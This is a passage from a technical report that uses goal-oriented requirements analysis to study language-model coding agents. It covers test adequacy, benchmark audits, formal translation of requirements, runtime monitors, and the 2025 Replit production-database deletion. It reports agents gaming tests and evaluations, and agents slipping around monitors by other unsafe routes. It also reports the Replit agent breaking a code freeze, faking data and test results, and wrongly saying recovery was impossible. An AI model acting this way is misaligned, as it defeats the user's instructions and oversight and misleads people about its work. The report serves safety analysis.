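|---|---|
| If the lower-case address matches no account, look up the address as typed and let the user in | Anyone can enter Ann's account with any password |
| Stop converting the typed address | Bill can't log in when his phone capitalizes the first letter |

Two more tests would catch these patches, but no finite set of tests makes TestsDetectFaults true for every possible patch, because a patch could be wrong only for a combination of address and password that no test covers. TestsDetectFaults is therefore a domain hypothesis, like "railway tracks are in good condition", and it is plausible only for the kinds of patch the language-model agent is likely to write.

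The breakdown also depends on who controls the tests. A domain property has to hold whatever the software does, but the agent writes the new test and may be able to edit the old ones. The analyst should therefore add a goal that existing tests stay unchanged, and treat the quality of the new test as another leaf goal.

### How often passing tests hide a fault

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real repair tasks from Python projects. It checks each patch with tests that the projects' developers wrote, but it runs only the test files they changed when they fixed the bug. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the developers' tests on patches that the benchmark had accepted from three repair tools, and 7.8% of the patches failed. These patches violate the subgoal of keeping the existing tests passing, which the benchmark only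 partly checks.

The other patches are a better test of the entailment. Wang and colleagues had a language model write further tests, and 29.6% of the accepted patches turned out to behave differently from the developers' own fix. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimate that 11% of all accepted patches are incorrect. (Multiplying the two percentages gives only 8.5%, so the estimate may include patches that failed the full set of tests.)

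One of the wrong patches resembles the patch that lets anybody into Ann's account. A mathematics library rejected valid points in one mode because its check for imaginary coordinates was faulty. The developers corrected the check, while the tool's patch turned it off in that mode. The error message disappeared and the tests passed, but the library now accepted invalid points.

Stricter tests find more faults. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that adds tests for code the original tests never run, then generates plausible but wrong patches and adds tests that reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. In 53 of the 500 tasks, however, the added tests were at first too strict because they required details of the developers' own fix, and the researchers had to revise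 or remove them.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests enforce details that the task description never mentions, and others let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI had recommended this harder benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), but it withdrew the recommendation. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if the estimate is right, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

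Faults can also get past the tests because a model aims at the tests instead of the task. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, measured the *time horizon* of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The result depends almost entirely on how one scores those attempts:

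| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures robust, but they suggest that whether TestsDetectFaults holds for the login task depends on how the patch was produced. Tests that catch most accidental mistakes may catch few patches written to satisfy the tests.

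### Translating the plan into logic

Once someone writes the login plan as formulas, a solver can search for a history that satisfies the subgoals but violates the parent goal. The search takes almost no time because there are only a handful of yes-or-no variables. Without TestsDetectFaults, the solver returns a history in which every test passes and OthersUnchanged is false. Translating the user's words into formulas is harder than running the search.

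Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had a language model do that translation. It turned each plan into a finite model for the model checker NuSMV and the plan's purpose into a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the operators ○, ◊, □ and U but no deadlines. They compared the model checker's verdicts with the language model's direct answer to whether the plan was valid:

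| Language model | Method | Correct verdicts | No verdict | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Model checking | 52.1% | 34.6% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | Direct answer | 80.4% | 0% | 1 |
| GPT-5 | Model checking | 95.9% | 6.9% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | Direct answer | 99.6% | 0% | 1 |

The accuracy figures exclude plans without a verdict. If those plans counted as failures, GPT-5's accuracy with the model checker would fall to about 89%. So the formal method was slower and less accurate. Ramani and colleagues value it for its guarantees, but these apply to the model that GPT-5 wrote of each plan. They report that some plans passed even though the models did not fully reflect them.

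The login task shows how this can happen. In these models, every action has preconditions and effects. A language model that translates "patch the program until the test passes" could easily record the effect as BugFixed. The model checker would then confirm that the plan eventually fixes the bug, because the translation implicitly assumed TestsDetectFaults. The benchmark's planning problems describe each action's effects, so the translator rarely has to guess them, but a patch that hasn't been written yet has no such description.

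Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six language models translate 15 single-sentence requirements five times each, and checked the 450 resulting formulas by hand. Depending on the model, between 63% and 83% were correct. The hardest requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions. Only 17% of its translations were correct, and four of the six models failed all five times.

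The usual mistake was to reverse the implication. Applied to the login task, the rule "you may edit any file except the existing tests" would become

¬ExistingTest(f) ⇒ MayEdit(f)

This places no limit on test files, so a history in which the language-model agent edits one satisfies it. The correct version has the form of a required precondition in KAOS:

Edit(f) ⇒ ¬ExistingTest(f)

Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 formulas that could come out true even when the system violated the requirement. Such errors are worse than invalid syntax because a program can detect invalid syntax. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a study of 112 aerospace requirements, GPT-4o missed timing that the text only implied. It also read "unless" as "not" (¬) instead of "until something happens" (W).

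Other studies report much lower accuracy. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o produced a formula with the right meaning in 8.3% of cases, and in 14.7% when it saw five examples first. Its main error was using propositions that did not match the ones supplied. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found a similar weakness in specialized translation systems, though its test sentences came from only 43 templates. Newcomb and Ochoa used newer models and let them choose their own propositions, which probably explains much of the gap. A tool that checks a coding task needs propositions that refer to actual files and test results, so Newcomb and Ochoa's figures may be too optimistic for this purpose.

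Tools that force the syntax to be correct can still produce formulas with the wrong meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) raised the share of syntactically valid formulas produced by Mistral-7B, a small model, from 10% to 92.8%, but only 38.5% of the formulas had the right meaning. *VeriPlan* (2025) takes a more promising approach. Its program fits each rule to a template, translates the formula back into plain language and asks the user to confirm it. A user could then notice that the rule about test files had turned into a rule about all the other files.

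Plan length is another limit. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found that existing systems verify plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies applied model checking to tasks like those in SWE-bench, which may take hundreds of actions. The login refinement avoids this limit because it describes only what each stage must achieve.

### Asking a second model

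A second language model can review the plan without formulas. The direct answers in the table above are a simple version of this, and GPT-5's were almost always right. Dantas and colleagues also describe a study of household tasks in which one model criticized a plan and another revised it. The reviewing models found up to 90% of the errors, with a precision of up to 100%, and 96.5% of the plans settled within three rounds. Dantas and colleagues rate that study at high risk of bias.

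OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro is closer to the login task, because the reviewers had to judge whether tests were adequate. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Language-model agents then examined the code, ran tests and looked at earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks.

The two groups agreed on the type of problem in 74% of cases. They differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers found this to be the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the language-model agents put the figure at 4.1%. This fault makes TestsDetectFaults false, so it is the one a reviewer of the login plan most needs to find. Both figures may be too low because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that accepts everything leaves few such records.

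A reviewer can be more useful if it has to produce a counterexample instead of an opinion. The program that Wang and colleagues used prompts a language model to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with another. It picks up to ten functions and requests ten test files for each, so one patch can require 100 files before any repairs. It also needs the developers' fix for comparison, which doesn't exist while a bug is open.

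For the second half of the login goal, however, the new version can be checked against the unpatched program instead of the developers' fix. OthersUnchanged requires the old and new versions to agree on every attempt outside the bug report. A second model could look for such attempts on which they disagree, perhaps by trying Ann's address with a wrong password or Bill's with a capital letter. Anyone can run the resulting test, so nobody has to trust the second model's judgement. If the search finds nothing, it may still have missed a difference.

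### Monitoring the subgoals

Some rules are easier to check while the language-model agent works. Monitoring software can block an edit to an existing test, confirm that the new test failed before the patch, and refuse a submission if the code has changed since the last test run. A finite record can reveal a violation of any of these rules.

Dantas and colleagues call this the most mature of the approaches they reviewed. They describe three systems:

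| System | How it works | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Checks each action against written rules | Prevented over 90% of unsafe runs by coding agents, at a cost of milliseconds per rule |
| Agent-C | Uses a solver to keep the model from generating a forbidden sequence of actions | Raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% |
| ProbGuard | Estimates the probability of a future violation from earlier runs | Reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% in household tasks |

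Agent-C also increased the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed, from 66.1% to 70.6%, because it replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. Blocking actions without replacing them can work much less well. In a study of customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the language-model agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They often found another unsafe route. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims, including this one, their lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in narrow areas.

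A monitor can only evaluate conditions it can observe. It can check whether the tests pass, but it can't fully check OthersUnchanged, which covers login attempts that nobody has made yet. Even perfect monitoring of all three subgoals would still let both bad patches through. It makes sense to check the refinement before monitoring the subgoals, since a monitor adds little if the subgoals don't guarantee what the user wants.

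### Three objections to using goal models

In *4D-ARE*, Yu and Zhao (2026) argue that goal-oriented methods are based on the right idea but are outdated. They propose their own method for language-model agents that explain business results to managers, and raise three objections to KAOS and related methods.

Language-model agents are probabilistic, but Yu and Zhao write that goal-oriented methods assume agents behave consistently. KAOS does not require an agent to produce the same output each time, because a goal permits a set of histories and the agent may choose among them. GPT 5.2, for example, was the most accurate model in Newcomb and Ochoa's results and also the least consistent, partly because it found several correct ways to write the same requirement.

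The objection is stronger when the variation includes failures. Ordinary KAOS requires every possible history to satisfy the login goal, and no language-model agent could guarantee that. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde designed satisfaction rates for agents that sometimes fail, but calculating them requires estimates and often involves assuming that failures are independent. Suppose the language-model agent writes a wrong patch in 10% of tasks, and a test written by somebody else misses 20% of wrong patches. Then 2% of tasks end with an undetected fault. If the agent also writes the test, and its patches are wrong because it misunderstood the bug, the test may repeat the misunderstanding every time, which would raise the figure to 10%. KAOS can represent this shared cause only if somebody notices it.

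Yu and Zhao argue that prohibitions must come first. They say goal-oriented methods treat obstacles as exceptions, whereas a language-model agent mainly needs to know what it must not do. They therefore convert obstacles into "boundary constraints", such as never recommending that a bank dismiss somebody. They overlook Avoid goals and required preconditions, two kinds of prohibition that are basic to KAOS. They also blur the useful distinction between an obstacle and a goal that resolves it. For example, "the agent edits a test" is an obstacle, and "no edits to existing tests" is one goal that could resolve it. Another resolution would be to store the tests where the agent can't change them.

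KAOS has an advantage because its pruning semantics allow anything that isn't forbidden, which suits a language-model agent that can run almost any command. But KAOS also assumes that an operation changes only its listed outputs, and nobody can list all the outputs of "run a command", so a list of prohibitions will have gaps. For example, it is safer to permit edits only to the login code than to name every file that must stay the same.

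Yu and Zhao's evidence that prohibitions help comes from a pilot at a commercial bank. Adding their full specification reduced violations from an average of 2.1 to 0.1 per answer. They made up the 20 test questions themselves, and one person counted the violations. They warn that these results are preliminary. The pilot also tested the specification only as a whole, so it can't show how much the prohibitions contributed.

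*Language-model agents are configured by prompts.* Yu and Zhao's last objection is that goal-oriented methods produce specifications for code, while a language-model agent needs a prompt. But a KAOS leaf goal can belong to a person as well as a program, and people too work from instructions in ordinary language. An analyst can assign "reproduce the bug in a test" to a language-model agent without deciding how to word it. (Whether the instruction will bind it is a separate question.)

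KAOS lacks a way to get from the leaf goal to the prompt. For the mine pump, an analyst can prove that a trigger and a precondition guarantee the goal, but no comparable proof exists for a paragraph of instructions, because a prompt has no exact meaning from which its effects follow. Yu and Zhao's method fills part of this gap by turning the answers from expert interviews into a prompt of about 200 lines. They acknowledge that the same specification may produce different behaviour with different models, so each change of model requires new tests. They also exclude autonomous agents and suggest that coding agents probably need their own method.

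Of the three objections, the one about prompts therefore shows the clearest gap in KAOS. The one about prohibitions mostly misdescribes KAOS, and the one about probability applies to KAOS's basic definitions but less to its later extensions.

### Goals that resist formalization

Somebody has to decide which effects count as "behaviour" in the login request, and the user may never have thought about it. If every measurable effect counts, a patch that makes logging in a millisecond slower violates OthersUnchanged, and almost no patch is acceptable. If the only effect that counts is whether a user gets in, a patch can write every password into a log file without violating OthersUnchanged.

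Tests often settle such questions by accident. If an existing test compares the full text of an error message, the wording becomes part of "other behaviour". In many of the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, hidden tests likewise enforce choices that the description left open. A formula has the same weakness if its writer has to guess what the user meant.

Other wishes, such as "keep the code easy to read", are soft goals with no clear test. A human or model reviewer could apply this one last by picking the most readable of several patches that pass. This keeps a vague judgement from outweighing a definite one, such as whether a wrong password lets somebody in.

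Replacing a vague goal with something countable is riskier. Yu and Zhao's goal is to answer a manager's question by explaining the causes of a result. They call an answer complete if it covers four areas: results, process, support and long-term context. Their specification raised the average number of areas covered from 1.2 to 3.8. But an answer can mention all four and still give the wrong cause, just as a patch can pass every test and still be wrong.

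### When the plan changes midway

Plans for coding tasks usually change during the work. Suppose the language-model agent starts converting all stored email addresses to lower case. Halfway through the website's database, it finds that Dan@example.com and dan@example.com belong to two different people. It abandons the conversion and plans to ignore capital letters when comparing addresses instead.

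In KAOS terms, the new plan is another alternative in an OR-refinement and has to guarantee the parent goal by itself. But it starts from a different situation. Half the addresses are already in lower case, and if the site prints them on invoices, some customers will see a different spelling. The check therefore has to include the current state among its premises, and the new plan needs a subgoal to restore the converted addresses. The new plan also has less time. If 35 minutes have passed, its subgoals must fit into the remaining 25.

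The parent goal also doesn't specify what should happen if the two people with similar addresses use the same password. In that case, the site can't determine from a login attempt which account to open. The language-model agent should ask the user rather than quietly change the goal, because a program that can rewrite the parent goal can make any plan pass an entailment check. The same applies if an existing test keeps failing and the new plan requires only the other tests to pass. Whoever runs the check should keep the original request where the agent can't edit it, and compare each revised plan with that request.

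Current tools give limited help with checking how an agent breaks down a task. Dantas and colleagues point out that static checks need a plan fixed in advance, while most language-model agents in use plan as they go. Monitors can follow a changing plan but check only one or a few steps ahead. Of the systems in the review, only Agent-C can generate a compliant alternative when it detects a violation, and it replaces a single action, not the rest of the plan.

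## Obstacle analysis of a coding agent that deleted a production database

The login task was invented, but a real case occurred in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application on Replit, an online service whose language-model agent writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted the application's live data even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change.

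### What happened, and what is disputed

Replit and its customer, SaaStr, agree that the agent deleted production data. Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as writing that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". A production database holds the data that an application's real users depend on, while a development database is for trying things out. SaaStr reports that the loss included 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It says a development session could reach them because Replit used a single database for both purposes, a possibility no one at SaaStr had considered.

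According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the language-model agent had a file of standing instructions to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. The agent later wrote that it had run the command "npm run db:push" without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. By convention, a command with this name changes a database's structure to match the program. The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post reporting that the rollback worked after all.

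The cause is less certain than most reports suggest. The account of the command and the panic comes from the language-model agent's own messages, and the agent was wrong about the rollback. The database also appeared empty before the command that supposedly emptied it, perhaps because a query had failed or something had already removed the data. According to NDTV, Masad promised a postmortem to determine exactly what happened.

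Accounts of the instructions differ too. SaaStr reports eleven warnings about the freeze in capital letters, but The Register links Lemkin's remark about eleven warnings to the agent's invention of 4,000 fictional people. The Stack notes that Lemkin never published his exact prompts, and considers "production" a grand word for a quickly built project. Lemkin called it a demo app, though with real data. Fortune reports that he recovered the data himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery.

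### A goal graph for the application

The goal graph below was reconstructed for this report after the event and is not the work of Replit or Lemkin. It has the same weakness as the London comparison, because the right obstacles are easy to find once you know what went wrong.

- The application is built without losing production data
  - The application does what the user asked
  - Avoid[DataLost]
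    - ApprovedChangesOnly
    - HarmlessApprovals
    - NoOtherLosses
  - Lost data is back within a day
    - The platform keeps a usable copy and restores it on request
    - The user requests the restoration in time

DataLost is true at any step where a record the user wants to keep disappears from production. AgentChange means the language-model agent changes production, and Approved means the user has approved that change.

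| Leaf goal | Formula | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|
| ApprovedChangesOnly | AgentChange ⇒ Approved | the language-model agent |
| HarmlessApprovals | AgentChange ∧ Approved ⇒ ¬DataLost | the user |
| NoOtherLosses | DataLost ⇒ AgentChange | the platform |

These three guarantee Avoid[DataLost]. If data disappeared at some step, the language-model agent must have changed production at that step, and the user must have approved the change. But then no data disappeared, which is a contradiction. The branch about restoring data is a backup for when one of the three fails.

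Negating each leaf goal gives a first list of obstacles:

| Responsible agent | Obstacle | In July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent | The application is faulty | Yes, and Lemkin reported fake data and false test results that hid the faults |
| Language-model agent | It changes production without approval | Yes, according to its own messages |
| User | The user approves a change that deletes data | Not reported |
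| Platform | Data disappears without any change by the language-model agent | Not reported, but the database did appear empty beforehand |
| Platform | There is no usable copy | No |
| User | The user doesn't request a restoration | Nearly, because the language-model agent had told Lemkin it was impossible |

Regression makes the unapproved change more specific. With a single database, every change to it is a change to production:

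DatabaseChange ⇒ AgentChange

Substituting this into ◊(AgentChange ∧ ¬Approved) gives

◊(DatabaseChange ∧ ¬Approved)

so even a routine test that writes to the database without approval is an obstacle. The Register reports that Lemkin later found that Replit couldn't guarantee to run a unit test without deleting a database. An analyst could have discovered the problem earlier by asking which database a test uses.

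### Requirement or assumption?

ApprovedChangesOnly is the formal version of "do not touch production". KAOS classifies a leaf goal as a requirement if the responsible agent is part of the software being built and as an assumption if it is not, so the classification depends on which software is being built. Replit builds the language-model agent, so for Replit the goal is a requirement. Lemkin was building a contacts application with the agent's help, so for him the goal was an assumption, as it would have been if he had hired a programmer.

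But the distinction depends on enforcement. A programmer can write code that never switches off the mine pump while the flag is on. A language model receives a written instruction along with the task, the code and the error messages, and produces a command that may or may not comply. The instruction probably makes a forbidden command less likely, but nobody can tell from its wording by how much. The library similarly assumes, without being able to enforce it, that staff will fetch a book once the coupon is issued. An instruction in a prompt is therefore best treated as an assumption, even by the company that builds the language-model agent.

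Ordinary programs also violate their requirements, but an engineer can trace a violation to particular code, correct it and test the fix. Lemkin could only repeat the instruction. On 20 July, after the language-model agent had generated an admission of a "catastrophic error of judgement", he tried to impose another freeze and reported that the agent broke it within seconds.

Even a language-model agent with a high compliance rate is likely to violate an instruction at least once over a long project. If the agent follows an instruction 999 times out of 1,000, and the instruction applies 1,000 times during the project, the probability of at least one violation is 63%, assuming each occasion is independent.

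*Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) argues that KAOS and Tropos, a related method, assume rational agents whose reasoning an engineer has written by hand, so it treats language-model agents as a new engineering problem. This assumption fits a pump controller, but KAOS also assigns goals to ambulance crews, whose reasoning no engineer wrote. An older criticism seems more relevant. According to *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012), KAOS specifications leave out communication between agents, although the system works only if each agent does its part. In the graph above, an analyst can write ApprovedChangesOnly next to the language-model agent without recording whether or how anyone told the agent about it.

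### Moving the goal to an access control

In its current documentation, Replit states that the language-model agent cannot modify the production database. The platform now has the goal

□¬AgentChange

Together with NoOtherLosses, this guarantees Avoid[DataLost] without relying on ApprovedChangesOnly. The instruction can stay in the prompt, where it may still protect work in the development database. For Replit, the new goal is a full requirement, because its engineers can test whether the platform rejects a forbidden command. For the customer, it is still an assumption, but one about Replit's access controls rather than about whether the model follows instructions.

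However, production sometimes has to change. When a user publishes a new version of an application, the platform applies the structural changes that the language-model agent made in development to the production database. This makes NoOtherLosses false, so the refinement needs different leaf goals:

| Leaf goal | Formula | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLockedOut | □¬AgentChange | the platform |
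| LossOnlyByPublishing | DataLost ⇒ AgentChange ∨ Publish | the platform |
| HarmlessPublishing | Publish ⇒ ¬DataLost | the user |

Data can disappear only if the language-model agent changes production or the user publishes. The first goal rules out changes to production by the agent, and the third ensures that publishing does no harm. The agent no longer has a leaf goal under Avoid[DataLost], and the leaf goal that may not be met is now the user's.

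### The announced measures and the obstacles that remain

Replit announced several measures within days, and most of them correspond to one of van Lamsweerde and Letier's resolution strategies:

| Measure | Strategy | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | Domain transformation | Some applications still share a database |
| No access to change production for the language-model agent | Agent substitution | Its changes reach production through publishing |
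| Staging environments for testing before release | Reduction | The user skips the test or overlooks the loss |
| One-click restore | Restoration | The click restores the code but not the data |
| Internal documentation for the language-model agent | Reduction | It still gives wrong advice about recovery |
| A planning-only mode | Prevention | Only an instruction keeps it from making changes |

The documentation measure addresses the false claim about the rollback. TechTarget quotes Masad as saying the agent lacked "the proper internal docs". He also promised Lemkin a refund, which compensates the customer but doesn't resolve an obstacle.

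Publishing is probably the most important remaining route to data loss. Replit warns the user about changes that could remove data, offers a temporary copy of production for testing, and waits for approval. But if the language-model agent has renamed a column, the platform drops the column's data unless the user confirms the new name when asked. The Register notes that Replit promotes its service with the story of an operations manager who had no coding skills. Such a user can approve a database change but may not be able to tell whether it is harmless. In KAOS terms, the goal HarmlessPublishing may be unrealizable by the person responsible for it.

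LossOnlyByPublishing also has an obstacle. The language-model agent wrote the published application's code, and the application must be able to write to production. A faulty clean-up routine could delete good records a week after publishing, even if nobody publishes again and the agent never touches the database. The access control does not prevent this, so somebody has to review or test the code.

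Replit also took time to separate the databases for every application. Under its older system, copying an application copied its database connection, so the original and the copy used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the incident. Users can also connect an application to another database, and the documented restriction seems to cover only the production database that Replit manages.

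Restoring data takes more than the one click that Masad mentioned. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default. Users can include the development database in the rollback, but they must restore the production database separately. A user in Lemkin's position who only clicked "rollback" could restore last week's code and still have an empty production database.

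The planning-only mode shows how responsibility for a goal can move back from the platform to the model. Replit (2025) released Plan mode in September, and Replit's *Plan Mode* says it lets users ask questions and plan without changing the application's code or data. Replit's current documentation tells users to ask for a plan in plain language, "without a separate mode", and to say so if they don't want it implemented. Unless the platform blocks changes during planning, a user who wants a freeze must again rely on an instruction. SaaStr had doubted from the start that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

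### Hazard analyses of language-model agents

Among published analyses, *From Failure to Alignment* has the most similar method to this one, starting from observed failures and working back to KAOS obstacles. It analyzes a pedestrian detector rather than a language-model agent. It distinguishes bad weather, which violates the assumption that the crossing is visible, from a pedestrian who is too small for the detector even in clear conditions. The second obstacle suggests specific fixes, such as adding children to the training data or braking more cautiously when the detector's confidence is low.

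Researchers studying language-model agents have turned to *STPA*, a hazard analysis method from safety engineering. Analysts first identify unacceptable losses, then map which people or programs give orders, what they control and what feedback they receive. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. Because STPA models orders and feedback, it covers the communication that KAOS leaves out.

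*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to a company that develops advanced AI. One of its two main concerns is that people lose control over the company's internal infrastructure or code. It asks about four kinds of scenario, which also fit the Replit case. The examples here are illustrations:

| Scenario | Example with the user in control |
|---|---|
| The feedback is correct, but the controller gives an unsafe order | The user ignores a warning and publishes a change that deletes data |
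| The controller acts unsafely because the feedback is wrong | The user abandons recoverable data because the language-model agent reports that recovery is impossible |
| The order is right but does not get through properly | The platform leaves the freeze instruction out of the text it sends to the model |
| The order gets through, but the response is not as expected | The model receives the freeze instruction and changes the database anyway |

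The last two scenarios are easy to confuse because the user sees a broken freeze in both. Engineers could fix a missing instruction by making sure the model always receives it, but this would not help when the model receives the instruction and ignores it. Lemkin's full prompts are not public, so outsiders can't tell which of the two happened.

People who supervise a language-model agent can also make unsafe decisions about the agent itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) considers operators of a system in which an AI agent flags conversations about planned bomb attacks. They might keep an inadequate agent running, withdraw it too late, update it unnecessarily, or put it back into service because they wrongly believe it is safe. Lemkin resumed work with Replit on 19 July, the day before he reported the next broken freeze.

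*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The paper identifies hazards including a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. From these hazards, it derives 21 principles for the tool's written output and 8 for the surrounding software, and ties them to enforcement points in the code. An enforcement point in the export step can block a faulty report even when the model has followed none of the principles for writing it.
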